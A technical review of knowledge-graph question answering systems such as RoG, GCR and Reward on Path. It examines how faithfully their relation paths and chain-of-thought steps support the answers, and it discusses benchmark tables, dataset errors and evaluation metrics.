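A path that includes entities ends at only one answer, so ten paths can give at most ten answers. About 12% of WebQSP questions have ten or more answers. A RoG plan has no such limit, because the search returns every entity it reaches.

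### What "faithful" means in the two papers

With GPT-4o-mini as the second model, GCR gave at least one correct answer to 92.2% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions. Its F1 scores were 74.1% and 61.7%, compared with RoG's 70.8% and 56.2%.

Both papers also report faithfulness, but neither uses the term to mean that the answer depends on the path. Luo and colleagues judge the faithfulness of RoG's plans by how many of the right answers they reach, so a spurious path that reaches the answer counts as fully faithful. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* measures the share of correct answers whose displayed path exists in the graph. GCR necessarily scores 100% on both datasets because the prefix tree contains only existing paths.

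Without the tree, only 48.1% of GCR's correct answers on CWQ came with a path that was in the graph. The rest came with a path that had at least one step the graph doesn't contain.

This makes a strong case for the constraint. It ensures that each step is a fact people can find in the graph, trace to its source and correct if it is out of date. Without it, they would have to look up every edge before taking a path seriously, and many paths would fail. People still have to judge whether the path is a good reason for the answer, but they can often do so by reading it. The constraint also avoids the repeated graph queries of systems such as Think-on-Graph, in which a language model explores the edges in several rounds. Because the tree comes from the current graph, a new fact can appear in a path without retraining.

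### Real edges, wrong relations

An example in *Graph-constrained Reasoning* shows why people still need to read the path. Asked for the name of a man's wife, the model answers wrongly without the constraint and correctly with it. But the correct answer comes from a path that runs from the man to one of his children and then to the child's parent. Every edge is in the graph, but two people can have a child without being married, so the same path could equally lead to an ex-partner.

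Shortest-path training may well encourage this. Freebase puts an extra node between spouses to represent their marriage, so the proper route from husband to wife takes two edges. If a couple in the training data have a child, the route through the child is equally short, and both routes become targets.

The constraint can even make some errors harder to notice. Suppose the graph has no ages for Obama's daughters. An unconstrained model might write Malia Obama → Age → 18 from memory, and a program could flag the step because it isn't in the graph. A constrained model can't write that step, so it has to finish with some other path, perhaps from Malia to her profession. That path is true but doesn't answer the question, and looking it up in the graph won't reveal the problem. The paper includes a similar failure, in which GCR produced an existing path that was irrelevant to the question.

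The guarantee doesn't depend on training, so it holds for any graph, but the paths may be less relevant on a graph the model wasn't trained on. In their slides, Luo, Zhao and colleagues report that GCR did well on commonsense questions with a graph it had not trained on, but that a medical graph brought only limited improvement. They suggest that specialised graphs might need further fine-tuning.

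### How often the paths match the reference

In *Reward on Path*, Gao's group compared both systems' relation paths with the annotated queries. The paper's own system learns to score paths that reach the same answer. The table lists these match rates alongside Hits@1 for the answers.

| System and dataset | Top path matches | At least one path matches | Top answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 62.3% | 76.2% | 78.3% |
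| GCR, WebQSP | 72.0% | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| RoG, CWQ | 45.1% | 62.3% | 53.7% |
| GCR, CWQ | 54.4% | 62.7% | 59.1% |

On WebQSP, RoG's top answer is correct more often than its top path matches the reference path. If both rates cover the same questions, at least 16% of the questions have a correct answer but a top path that doesn't match, which is about a fifth of RoG's correct answers. For GCR, the minimum is about 11% of the questions, even though all its paths exist in the graph. The minimums on CWQ are lower, 9% for RoG and 5% for GCR, but only because the answers there are worse. The true figures could be much higher on both datasets, since the calculation assumes that every matching path came with a correct answer.

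Not all the mismatches are spurious paths. The answering model reads several paths, so it may have used a better one further down the list. Some paths may also differ from the reference only in name. Freebase has one relation from a composer to a composition and another for the reverse, and a strict comparison could count one of them as wrong. A match on CWQ can also overstate a system's performance, because one matching chain is only part of the justification for a conjunctive question.

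The match rate for GCR's top path is about ten points higher than for RoG's on both datasets. This gap can't be attributed entirely to the prefix tree, because GCR's paths also come from a different fine-tuned model. On CWQ, the two systems have almost the same share of questions with at least one matching path, even though GCR produces ten paths in its standard setting and RoG produces only three plans.

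RoG and GCR both have lower answer scores here than in their original papers. RoG's Hits@1 on WebQSP is 78.3% instead of 85.7%, and GCR finds at least one correct answer for 86.9% of the questions instead of 92.2%, despite using GPT-4o as its second model. Gao's group had a competing system to promote, but a careless rerun is less likely because Linhao Luo, the first author of the RoG and GCR papers, is also an author of the group's paper.

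### When the answering model has the right path

The table also shows the opposite failure. For at least 4.7% of WebQSP questions, GCR had the reference path among its ten but still ranked a wrong answer first. RoG did the same on at least 8.6% of CWQ questions. The answering model may have followed another path, misread the right one or relied on memory. For a conjunctive question, it may also have lacked the second chain.

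How much an answer relies on the model's memory probably depends on the model. Canedo didn't test RoG or GCR, but did give models another question's triples while allowing them to use their own knowledge. GPT-5 largely disregarded the irrelevant triples and scored an F1 of 0.387, slightly more than the 0.334 it scored with no triples. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever answered correctly when given them, scoring 0.027. GCR lets its users choose the second model, and that choice could change how closely the answers follow the paths, even if the paths stay the same.

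Checking whether the final answer is an entity on one of the supplied paths would catch some of these cases, since an answer that isn't on any of them came from somewhere else. If the answer is on a path, the test of changing Malia's age to 25 still applies. GCR's rebuilt prefix tree would force any path through her age to end at 25, but it doesn't constrain the second model's answer.

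## Reward on Path: choosing among paths that reach the same answer

RoG and GCR both learn from the shortest paths to the right answer, but several paths can often reach it. *Reward on Path* gives the example of a question about the nationality of someone's sibling. In its graph, the relation path sibling → nationality leads from Elon Musk to his brother Kimbal, and then to the USA, Canada and South Africa. The one-step path nationality skips the brother and still reaches correct answers. Training data that list only the countries can't show which path fits the question. The two-way teacher that He and colleagues built for NSM doesn't solve this, because both paths connect the topic entity to the answer.

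Gao's group trained a small network to score such paths, still using only questions and answers. They then used its scores to train a language model that writes relation paths.

### Joint rewards and individual penalties

For each training question, a search program collects relation paths of up to two edges on WebQSP and three on CWQ. It keeps every path that reaches an annotated answer and adds a random sample of paths that don't. The scoring network, which has about half a million trainable parameters, takes the question and the relation names as input and gives each path $z$ a score $s(q,z)$. A sigmoid $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1.

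The usual training method would treat every path that reaches an answer as correct. Gao's group instead put all the paths that reach the same answer $a$ into one group, $Z_a$, and require only that the group as a whole does well. The group's estimate is an average that gives more weight to paths with higher scores:

$$\omega_a(z) = \frac{e^{s(q,z)}}{\sum_{z' \in Z_a} e^{s(q,z')}}, \qquad \hat y_a = \sum_{z \in Z_a} \omega_a(z)\,\sigma(s(q,z))$$

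Each path also gets a penalty of its own for the wrong entities it retrieves. If $E_z$ is the set of entities at the end of path $z$ and $A$ is the set of annotated answers, the path's impurity is the share of its entities that are wrong:

$$\xi_z = 1 - \frac{|E_z \cap A|}{|E_z|}$$

The full loss combines the two parts. $Z$ is the set of all candidate paths, and $A^+$ contains the answers that at least one of them reaches:

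$$L = -\frac{1}{|A^+|}\sum_{a \in A^+} \ln \hat y_a \;-\; \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z \in Z} \xi_z \ln\big(1 - \sigma(s(q,z))\big)$$

Suppose that Ann is Canadian and her brother Ben is both Canadian and French. For the question "What is Ann's nationality?", the answer is Canada and there are two candidate paths:

- Nationality retrieves only Canada, so its impurity is 0.
- Sibling → nationality retrieves Canada and France, so its impurity is 1/2.

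Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.8 for both paths. The nationality path has no penalty, and the detour through Ben has a penalty of ½ × −ln 0.2 = 0.80, or 0.40 after averaging over the two paths. Lowering the detour's $\sigma$ to 0.2 cuts the total loss from about 0.6 to about 0.3. The group's estimate hardly changes, because the nationality path now has most of the weight. If the loss treated both paths as correct, the same change would raise the average loss from 0.22 to 0.92, so training would keep the detour.

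The question "What is the nationality of Ann's brother?" has two answers, Canada and France. The shortcut that follows the nationality relation directly from Ann is the wrong path, but it gets no penalty because it retrieves only Canada, which is a correct answer. Only the path through her brother Ben reaches France, so that path has to score high. It also reaches Canada, so the shortcut is then unnecessary.

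If Ben were only Canadian, the two paths would retrieve the same country, and neither part of the loss could distinguish them. The network would have to rely on what it learned from other families, where questions containing "brother" go with the relation sibling. Seeing the question does seem to matter. When Gao's group hid it from the scoring network, the finished system's F1 fell from 81.9% to 62.6% on WebQSP and from 62.8% to 46.8% on CWQ. Two relations that lead to the same entities throughout the training data would still be hard to tell apart.

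The penalty can also apply to a path that the question needs. For "Which of Barack Obama's children is 18?", the relation Children retrieves both Malia and Sasha, so its impurity is 1/2. The path is correct, but it covers only one of the question's two conditions. This probably happens often in CWQ, where many questions have more than one condition.

### How often each scorer finds the reference path

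To test the scores, Gao's group took 200 training questions from each dataset, all with more than one path to an answer. Several scorers ranked these paths, and the table shows how often each scorer ranked the reference path first.

| Scorer | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between question and path embeddings | 56.9% | 29.3% |
| Overlap with the true answers (F1) | 71.3% | 22.2% |
| Network trained to accept every answer-reaching path | 55.7% | 25.7% |
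| Network trained to rank answer-reaching paths above others | 72.8% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 56.5% |
| Learned reward | 90.2% | 71.8% |

The learned reward beats the two other trained networks by at least 17 points on WebQSP and 41 on CWQ. All three have the same design and candidate paths, so the lead must come mainly from the loss, which makes this comparison the best evidence for the method.

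Scoring paths by their overlap with the true answers works surprisingly badly on CWQ, given that it uses the answers directly. As in the example of Obama's children, the likely reason is that a reference path covering one condition of a question can retrieve many wrong entities, and an unrelated path may happen to end at the right one.

The learned reward was trained on the answers to all of these questions, though not on their reference paths. On development-set questions, which were not used in training, it found the reference path for 88.3% on WebQSP and 70.3% on CWQ, compared with 83.3% and 59.7% for GPT-4o. Its advantage therefore doesn't come only from memorizing the training answers. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer language model might well close the gap.

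The CWQ question about the newspaper Khorshid has five candidate paths, including one through films about the area where the newspaper circulates. The learned reward preferred the reference path. GPT-4o instead chose the shortcut to the newspaper's own language when prompted with the method from *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, which has a language model select sensible paths for training.

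Every scorer finds the reference path less often as the number of answer-reaching paths grows. The learned reward's accuracy declines most slowly, so its lead over the other scorers, including GPT-4o, widens. But Gao's group pooled the two datasets for this comparison. If most questions with many candidate paths come from CWQ, some of the decline may be due to harder questions rather than the number of paths.

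### Training a language model with the scores

Llama 3.1 8B generates the paths. RoG's training gives every shortest path an equal target probability, whereas Gao's group converts the learned scores into target probabilities, so paths with higher scores get larger targets. In a second stage, the model generates eight paths for each question. A path that reaches no answer receives a reward of 0, and any other path receives its learned score $\sigma(s(q,z))$. Training then favors paths with higher rewards than the others for the same question.

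For a new question, the model writes five paths from each topic entity, and a search program follows them through the graph. GPT-4o receives the relation names and the entities at the end of each path and writes the answer.

The table shows F1 scores for several versions of this training and for RoG with two sets of targets.

| System and training | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.9% | 62.8% |
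| First stage only | 80.8% | 61.5% |
| Equal targets, then a reward for reaching any answer | 77.8% | 59.5% |
| Second stage only | 44.9% | 37.2% |
| RoG with shortest paths | 67.0% | 53.6% |
| RoG with the highest-scoring path | 72.4% | 57.7% |

Most of the benefit comes from the better targets in the first stage. When only the training paths change, RoG's F1 rises by 5.4 points on WebQSP and 4.1 on CWQ.

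The lead over other recent systems is less clear. *Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to select training paths. It adds facts next to the topic entity and the answer, because a shortest path can omit evidence that a question needs. Its F1 on CWQ is 62.5%, only 0.3 points lower. Gao's group emphasise that their method needs no language model to label the training paths. They estimate that labelling them with GPT-4o would cost about $22 for WebQSP and $318 for CWQ, so the saving is modest at this scale.

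Another way to get better training paths is to write the questions from them. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) had a language model write questions from small pieces of Wikidata, so they knew the supporting facts for each question. On four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths were among these facts. RoG found at least one correct answer for 67.5% of questions when trained on the known paths, compared with 64.2% when trained on shortest paths. The share of its retrieved triples that were supporting facts was 24% with the known paths and 10% with shortest paths.

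These results don't depend on the learned scores in *Reward on Path*, but they support its main idea that better training paths improve answers. The answers improved much less than the evidence, though.

### Several paths can be legitimate

A path that differs from the reference path isn't always wrong. Cattaneo and colleagues give an example of each kind:

- "What is the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild?" has a reference path through his child and grandchild to "saint". Gregory is also a saint, so one edge from him reaches the same answer, but for the wrong person.
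- "Which country is home to the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge?" has a reference path through Emmen to the Netherlands. A direct edge from Nieuw-Weerdinge to the Netherlands is just as good a reason.

A strict comparison with the reference path would count both shortcuts as errors. Inverse relations, such as child and father, cause the same problem. *AdaPath* uses expert ratings alongside automatic scores because an exact match can't show whether a different path still makes sense. *HiddenPathQA* (2026) instead discards any question for which a single relation means the same as the whole reference path.

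One case that *Reward on Path* presents as a success could equally count against the reference. The WebQSP question is "Who were Demeter's siblings?", and the annotated answer is Zeus. A version trained without the learned reward writes the path parents → children, which the paper calls spurious. This path retrieves Hera, Poseidon, Hestia, Hades and Zeus, who are all Demeter's siblings in Greek mythology, while the reference path finds only Zeus. (The version still answers wrongly, because it returns the codes of two unnamed Freebase nodes from another path.) If this were a training question, parents → children would have an impurity of 4/5, and training would discourage it because the annotated answer is incomplete.

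The preference for one legitimate path over another may also favor the learned reward in the comparison with GPT-4o. The reward's training answers come from the same annotated queries as the reference paths, so it can learn the annotators' habits. GPT-4o received no such training, and some of the paths counted as its errors on CWQ may be ones that a careful reader would accept. People could judge the paths on which the two disagree to find out how many.

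### A hand audit of the datasets

The datasets also contain mistakes. For *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets. Two annotators independently reviewed each pair and settled disagreements by discussion. They considered whether the answer was factually correct, whether the question was clear and, where a dataset had queries, whether the query matched the question.

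| Dataset | Pairs checked | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 100 | 52% |
| CWQ | 300 | 49.3% |
| MetaQA | 60 | 20% |
| All 16 datasets | more than 1,000 | 57% on average |

With 100 pairs, the WebQSP figure could be off by about ten percentage points either way, but even the top of that range would be poor for such a widely used test. The audit's figure for MetaQA is less certain, because the sample is small and the paper reports 25% in its text but 20% in its table.

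These error rates are for questions and answers, not reference paths, and a path can be correct even when the listed answer is outdated or incomplete. For "Who is the president of Peru now?", WebQSP lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, but a path from Peru to its president would still be right. In MetaQA, the auditors faulted a question about the release dates of a director's films because the answer list lacks a film from 2023. Since MetaQA's questions come from templates, the path from film to director to other films to years is correct by construction. A low audit score is therefore weak evidence about the quality of MetaQA's paths.

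Other errors almost certainly affect the reference path. WebQSP's answer to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" is 2005, so the query must follow a relation to a date instead of a place. One CWQ question asks for the time zone of a location, but its listed answers are forms of government. A system that matched the reference path for either question would follow the wrong relation.

Mismatches also arise because paid workers reworded CWQ's questions. If a worker changed a question's meaning, the reference path would still fit the program's original question but not the reworded one that systems have to answer.

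Zhang and colleagues publish one correctness rate per dataset, so their audit doesn't show how many reference paths are wrong. A separate count would be valuable, particularly for CWQ. Until someone publishes one, a difference of a point or two between networks isn't informative, but a large difference such as 71.8% against 30.0% still is, because both networks had the same faulty references.

### Agreement with annotators and use of the path

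Better supervision makes the generated paths match the annotated ones more often. The system's top path matches the annotated path for 83.1% of WebQSP questions and 68.6% of CWQ questions, 11 and 14 points more than GCR's. When GPT-4o writes the answers in both systems, the gain in Hits@1 over GCR is much smaller, from 82.9% to 86.0% on WebQSP and from 59.1% to 65.3% on CWQ.

Part of the reason is that the answering model often fails even when it has the right path. Gao's group examined the test questions that their system answered wrongly or incompletely, 490 on WebQSP and 1,616 on CWQ. In more than half of them, the reference path was among the paths GPT-4o received. These cases make up about 17% of all WebQSP questions and 24% of all CWQ questions, though some of the failures may be errors in the listed answers.

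*Less but Sufficient* reports a similar result for seven open language models that received facts from the annotated path itself. On average, they gave exactly the right set of answers for 64.6% of WebQSP questions and 35.2% of CWQ questions. Gaps in the graph left the path empty for 8% of WebQSP questions and 22% of CWQ questions. Even if the models got all of these wrong, they had the path and still failed on at least 27% of WebQSP questions and 42% of CWQ questions.

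A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the path either. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, call a graph-querying agent's answer correct if it matches the expected one, reached if the answer entity appeared in the retrieved facts, and supported if those facts are enough to derive it. They added a reward for retrieving the supporting triples, which raised the share retrieved from 72.9% to 78.3% on one set of Wikidata questions and from 51.4% to 58.6% on the questions by Cattaneo's group. Retrieving more of these triples makes answers easier to check, but an agent could retrieve all of them and still answer from memory.

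In *Reward on Path*, GPT-4o could also use the retrieved entities without using the relations. Two paths that end at the same entities give it the same list of possible answers, whether or not the relations fit the question. On WebQSP, 67.0% of the entities retrieved by the system's paths are correct, compared with 34.7% for GCR. On CWQ, the figures are 25.0% and 14.3%. Shorter lists with fewer wrong entities could explain much of the gain in answers, even if GPT-4o did not use the relation names.

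One could test this by keeping the entities and replacing the relation names with unrelated ones. For the question about Ann's brother, the prompt would show Canada and France at the end of a path labelled employer → headquarters. If GPT-4o still gave both countries as his nationalities, the displayed relations would not have determined its answer. Gao's group don't report such a test. Their ablations show that the choice of paths affects the answers, but they don't show whether GPT-4o relies on the relations that make one path a better explanation than another.

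## Checking a language model's written steps against the graph

RoG, GCR and *Reward on Path* all give a language model paths from the graph. A language model can also answer a multi-hop question without a graph, using what it learned in training, and write out its reasoning in numbered sentences before the answer. This is called chain-of-thought. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) checked these sentences against a graph in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*. They found that many correct answers came without a valid path, although their check makes errors and is probably too strict.

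### From a sentence to a triple

The prompt has five worked examples that show the model how to write one short fact per step. For each step, a program then looks for the triple that resembles it most. It turns every triple into a crude sentence, such as "Malia Obama Age 18", and converts both the triples and the step into vectors with a pretrained network. It takes the ten closest triples and scores each one:

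$$\tilde\tau = \frac{\tau + \epsilon_h + \epsilon_t}{3}$$

Here $\tau$ is the similarity of the two vectors, and $\epsilon_h$ and $\epsilon_t$ measure how well the names of the head and tail match the wording of the step, on a scale from 0 to 1. The triple with the highest score represents the step.

The resulting path has a factual error if any of its triples scores below 0.7. If the facts pass, the program checks that each triple starts at the entity where the previous one ended. If the steps also join up, it checks the final answer. Only a path that passes all three checks counts as valid.

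In one example, the model has to name the currency of the country that also used the Brazilian cruzado. The reference path goes from the cruzado to Brazil, which formerly used it, and then to the Brazilian real. The model first writes that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, and then that Brazil is the country where the cruzado was used. It answers "Brazilian real".

Both sentences match the same triple, (Brazilian cruzado, currency formerly used, Brazil). Each names both entities in full, so a vector similarity of 0.8, for instance, would give a score of (0.8 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.93, and both would pass the fact check. But the program correctly reports a break, because the first step ends at Brazil and the second starts at the cruzado. Both sentences and the answer are true, but the model never wrote that Brazil uses the real. A person could easily miss this gap, because the second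 sentence words the same fact differently and so looks like a new step.

### Correct answers without a valid path

Nguyen and colleagues tested six models from 2023 on 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, all of which need at least two hops. Some responses ignored the format or declined to answer. If $V$ responses have a valid path, $I$ an invalid one, $A$ decline and $U$ ignore the format, the reasoning score is the F1 of

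$$P = \frac{V}{V+I}, \qquad R = \frac{V}{V+I+A+U}$$

The answer score works in the same way. The gap is the difference between the two scores, in percentage points.

| Model | CWQ answer | CWQ reasoning | Gap | GrailQA answer | GrailQA reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5% | 25.2% | 11.3 | 16.4% | 2.1% | 14.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 32.5% | 19.4% | 13.1 | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7 |
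| Qwen 14B | 40.4% | 27.4% | 13.0 | 18.8% | 2.1% | 16.7 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5% | 15.9% | 28.6 | 18.3% | 1.0% | 17.3 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.8% | 34.0% | 15.8 | 22.1% | 2.9% | 19.2 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9% | 37.1% | 12.7 | 23.7% | 4.2% | 19.5 |

Across all responses, ChatGPT answered 48.2% of the CWQ questions correctly and gave a valid path for 35.9%, so at least a quarter of its correct answers had no valid path. By the same calculation, at least 82% of its correct answers on GrailQA had no valid path.

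The paper concludes that the gap between answer and reasoning scores grows with model size, perhaps because larger models know more answers and have less need to reason. The CWQ figures don't support that trend. ChatGPT has a smaller gap than Qwen 7B, and Vicuna, a mid-sized model, has the largest. On GrailQA the gap mostly grows with size, but the reasoning scores are so close to zero that the gap nearly equals the answer score. ChatGPT has the highest ratio of valid paths to correct answers on both datasets.

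Nguyen's group tried two other ways of prompting. In one, each worked example included a plan, meaning the relation path that leads to its answer. This raised the reasoning scores on CWQ by 0.5 to 4.3 points. In the other, they sampled four outputs per question, which raised the scores by 1.9 to 5.4 points. These figures are for the best of the four outputs rather than the usual majority vote, so some improvement was likely even if the model became no more reliable. With either method, the average gap on CWQ stayed at about 14 to 16 points.

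### Can the models recognise a valid path?

A model might write bad paths because it can't tell a good path from a bad one. To test this separately, Nguyen's group showed the models a CWQ question, its answer and a path, and asked whether the path was a valid way to derive the answer. Some paths came from the reference queries. The others were reference paths with randomly replaced entities or shuffled triples, or paths from other questions.

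The table shows how often four of the models judged each kind correctly without worked examples.

| Model | Valid | Entities replaced | Shuffled | Irrelevant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 94.9% | 94.7% | 61.4% | 48.0% | 74.8% |
| Vicuna 33B | 83.5% | 99.4% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 92.8% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 18.8% | 99.5% | 95.9% | 97.6% | 78.0% |
| ChatGPT | 70.3% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 96.1% | 89.9% |

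A program that rejected every path would average 75% on this test, because three of the four kinds of path are invalid. The averages are therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that the models can recognize valid reasoning. LLaMA2 comes close to rejecting everything, since it rejected 81% of the valid paths. Vicuna has the best average on this test but the worst reasoning score on CWQ, so the test doesn't predict how well a model writes its own steps.

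The invalid paths are also fairly easy to spot. An irrelevant path leads to the wrong entity, so a model can reject it by comparing its last entity with the answer in the prompt. Spurious paths, such as the detour from Barack Obama through Michelle to Sasha's age, would be much harder to reject, but the test doesn't include them.

Shuffled paths are a special case because reordering the facts doesn't change what they prove. In either order, the facts that Alex Chilton died in New Orleans and that he composed "Downs" show where the composer died. A model that accepts a shuffled path has broken the prompt's rule about order but hasn't made a logical mistake. ChatGPT accepted shuffled paths much more often when it had worked examples and wrote out its reasoning first, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.4% to 59.0%.

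One of those worked examples is doubtful. It presents the path from the 1946 World Series through the St. Louis Cardinals to Roger Dean Stadium as a factual error, but RoG retrieved the same path from Freebase.

### Mistakes in the marking

The threshold of 0.7 is lenient about relations. When a step names both entities in full, the score reaches 0.7 with a vector similarity of just 0.1. The program would therefore probably match a sentence saying that Barack Obama is Malia Obama's brother to (Barack Obama, Children, Malia Obama). In a real response, the model wrote that Rihanna was raised in Barbados, and the program similarly matched this to her nationality.

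The threshold requires a close match on names. If a step names the head but nothing similar to the tail, the score can't exceed 2/3, however close the meaning. One model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut, while the graph gives her place of death as Easton, a town in Connecticut. The closest triple scored 0.57, so a true statement counted as a factual error.

A true step also fails if the graph doesn't contain it. This problem is worse because Nguyen's group didn't search all of Freebase. To keep the graph small, they combined only the facts that the datasets' own reference queries return. If a model reaches the answer by a different but legitimate route, the graph may contain none of the facts it used. Most of the errors the program reported were factual, and an unknown share of them must be true facts that this small graph leaves out.

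To measure the program's accuracy, two PhD students judged 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. The program correctly classified 96.0% of the responses they considered invalid, but only 83.9% of those they considered valid. When it classified a path as valid, they agreed 95.4% of the time. If these rates hold in general, about 41% of ChatGPT's responses have a valid path, rather than 35.9%, and the gap between that share and the share with correct answers shrinks from 12 points to about 7.

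This agreement is good, but the students had the reference paths and counted a step as wrong if its entities or relation weren't on them, so both they and the program would mark a sound but unusual route as an error. The students also didn't judge any GrailQA responses, which makes the very low scores on that dataset hard to interpret. A reasoning score of 4% next to an answer score of 24% could mean that ChatGPT guessed well, or that the matching works badly on GrailQA's questions.

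A false fact in the graph causes the opposite mistake, because a false step that agrees with it will pass. *Less but Sufficient* tested this with a different check, of whether the supplied facts yield an answer through the relations the question seems to ask for. When the experimenters replaced a fact needed for the answer with a wrong one, the check almost always missed it. Another check looked for contradictions between facts, but it works only when a second path connects the same two entities. Only 2.5% of the facts between named entities in the selected WebQSP and CWQ contexts had such a path.

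The check also passed answers based on misread questions. On held-out test questions, 81.5% of the answers that passed were right on WebQSP and 62.1% on CWQ. Accepting only cases with exactly one possible answer raised these figures to 89.8% and 95.9%, but left only 18% of WebQSP questions and 5% of CWQ questions with an answer.

Nguyen's check doesn't test at all whether the relations fit the question, as long as the path connects the right entities. The comparison with the question comes only from a separate score, the edit distance between the written path and the reference path. (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Path Matters*, use an edit distance for walks that a model actually takes through a graph.)

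A valid path also doesn't show that the answer depended on it. One model wrote that Corfu is in Greece and that people in Greece speak Greek, and then answered "Greek". It may have associated Corfu with the Greek language from the start. Counterfactual graphs can't settle this, because the model is never given the graph. A test would instead have to replace Greece with Italy in the model's first step and let the model continue from there. If it then answered "Italian", that would be good evidence that it was using its written steps.

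### Newer models

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 are long out of date, and current models make far fewer factual mistakes. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step questions, partly from Wikidata triples, and had people check every step. One question asks which Irish party was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where the number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people. There are 35 such committees, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. The researchers also gave the models each step as a separate multiple-choice question, along with the answers to the earlier steps.

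| Model, reasoning step by step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 72.6% |

Every model does worst on the last step, even when given the correct answers to the earlier steps. Earlier mistakes also carry forward. When the models answered directly and built on their own earlier answers, the error rate at the last step was 33.0%, 4.7 percentage points higher than when they were given the correct ones.

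These figures show which steps a model can answer when asked about them separately, not which steps it writes when answering the whole question. Even when the models got all four steps right separately, they answered only about 60% of the whole questions correctly without written reasoning. Reasoning step by step added about 22 points in these cases, but nothing when the models had three of the four facts wrong. Written steps therefore seem to help models combine facts they already know.

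*Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) examined Search-R1, a 2025 system that searches text while it reasons, and also found flawed intermediate steps behind some correct answers. Error-free runs were rarer on questions that needed more steps. The paper's checker compares each step with both the question and the evidence, which would catch some of the wrong relations that Nguyen's check misses.

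In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on questions about long texts and concluded that a coherent chain and a correct answer don't show that a model used every hop. The model may have relied on memory, a shorter path or only part of the evidence.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't necessarily make its steps more accurate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies in which such models made up facts more often than ordinary ones. The survey stops at June 2025, so it predates the models that Gu's group tested. None of these newer studies repeats Nguyen's measurement, so it is unclear how large the gap on CWQ would be today.

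### Claims that carry a source label

A model can label its own sentences, instead of a program guessing which triple each one refers to. *KG-TRACES* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to mark each step as either taken from the graph or inferred from the model's own knowledge. The system retrieves its paths the same way as RoG. A larger model, which was given the correct answer, wrote the training explanations and chose the labels.

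To check the labels, Wu's group took 300 test questions whose responses contained both kinds. They removed the labels from the responses and asked another language model, GPT6-Sol, whether the supplied paths supported each claim.

| Label | Claims | Supported by the paths |
|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,745 | 81.0% |
| Inferred | 814 | 26.0% |

The labels are clearly informative, but two kinds of error occur at similar rates. Some claims labelled as inferred are in fact in the paths, which does little harm. Others are labelled as coming from the graph but aren't there, which is worse because a user is likely to trust them without checking. There were 331 claims of this second kind, more than a third of all the unsupported ones. A program or a person can check claims labelled as coming from the graph against the supplied paths, which is much easier than checking them against everything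 a model might know.

A claim that the graph supports may still have come from the model's memory. The system correctly answers 76.6% of WebQSP questions and 56.5% of CWQ questions without any paths, and 87.1% and 65.6% with paths from the graph. For a third of CWQ questions, none of its three best relation paths can be followed in the graph.

The labels are meant for the reader, and removing them hardly affects the answers. With graph paths alone, Hits@1 rose slightly without the labels, to 88.1% on WebQSP and 68.1% on CWQ.

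### Knowledge-Grounded Rate and Faithful-F1

Liu and colleagues use a record of what the program did to assign a source to the whole answer. Their system, Compositional Chain-of-Relations (CCoR), builds a main chain of relations to find candidate answers and, where needed, a constraint chain to filter them. One example question is which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. The main chain finds eight teams, and the constraint chain looks up their fight songs and leaves only Washington Huskies football.

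Here the answer comes wholly from the graph and gets a weight of 1. If the constraint chain had failed, a language model would have chosen among the eight teams from memory, for a weight of 0.5. If the main chain had failed, the language model would have answered alone, for a weight of 0. The Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over $N$ questions, and Faithful-F1 multiplies it by the ordinary F1 of the answers:

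$$\mathrm{KGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i, \qquad \text{Faithful-F1} = \mathrm{KGR} \times \mathrm{F1}$$

All systems in the next table use GPT-4.1-mini. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph explore the graph entity by entity and keep only a few entities at each step.

| System | WebQSP F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 | CWQ F1 | KGR | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no graph | 46.4% | 0% | 0% | 35.2% | 0% | 0% |
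| Think-on-Graph | 57.5% | 56.5% | 32.5% | 41.2% | 30.3% | 12.5% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0% | 63.3% | 40.5% | 42.2% | 37.1% | 15.7% |
| CCoR | 78.0% | 90.4% | 70.5% | 57.8% | 69.1% | 39.9% |

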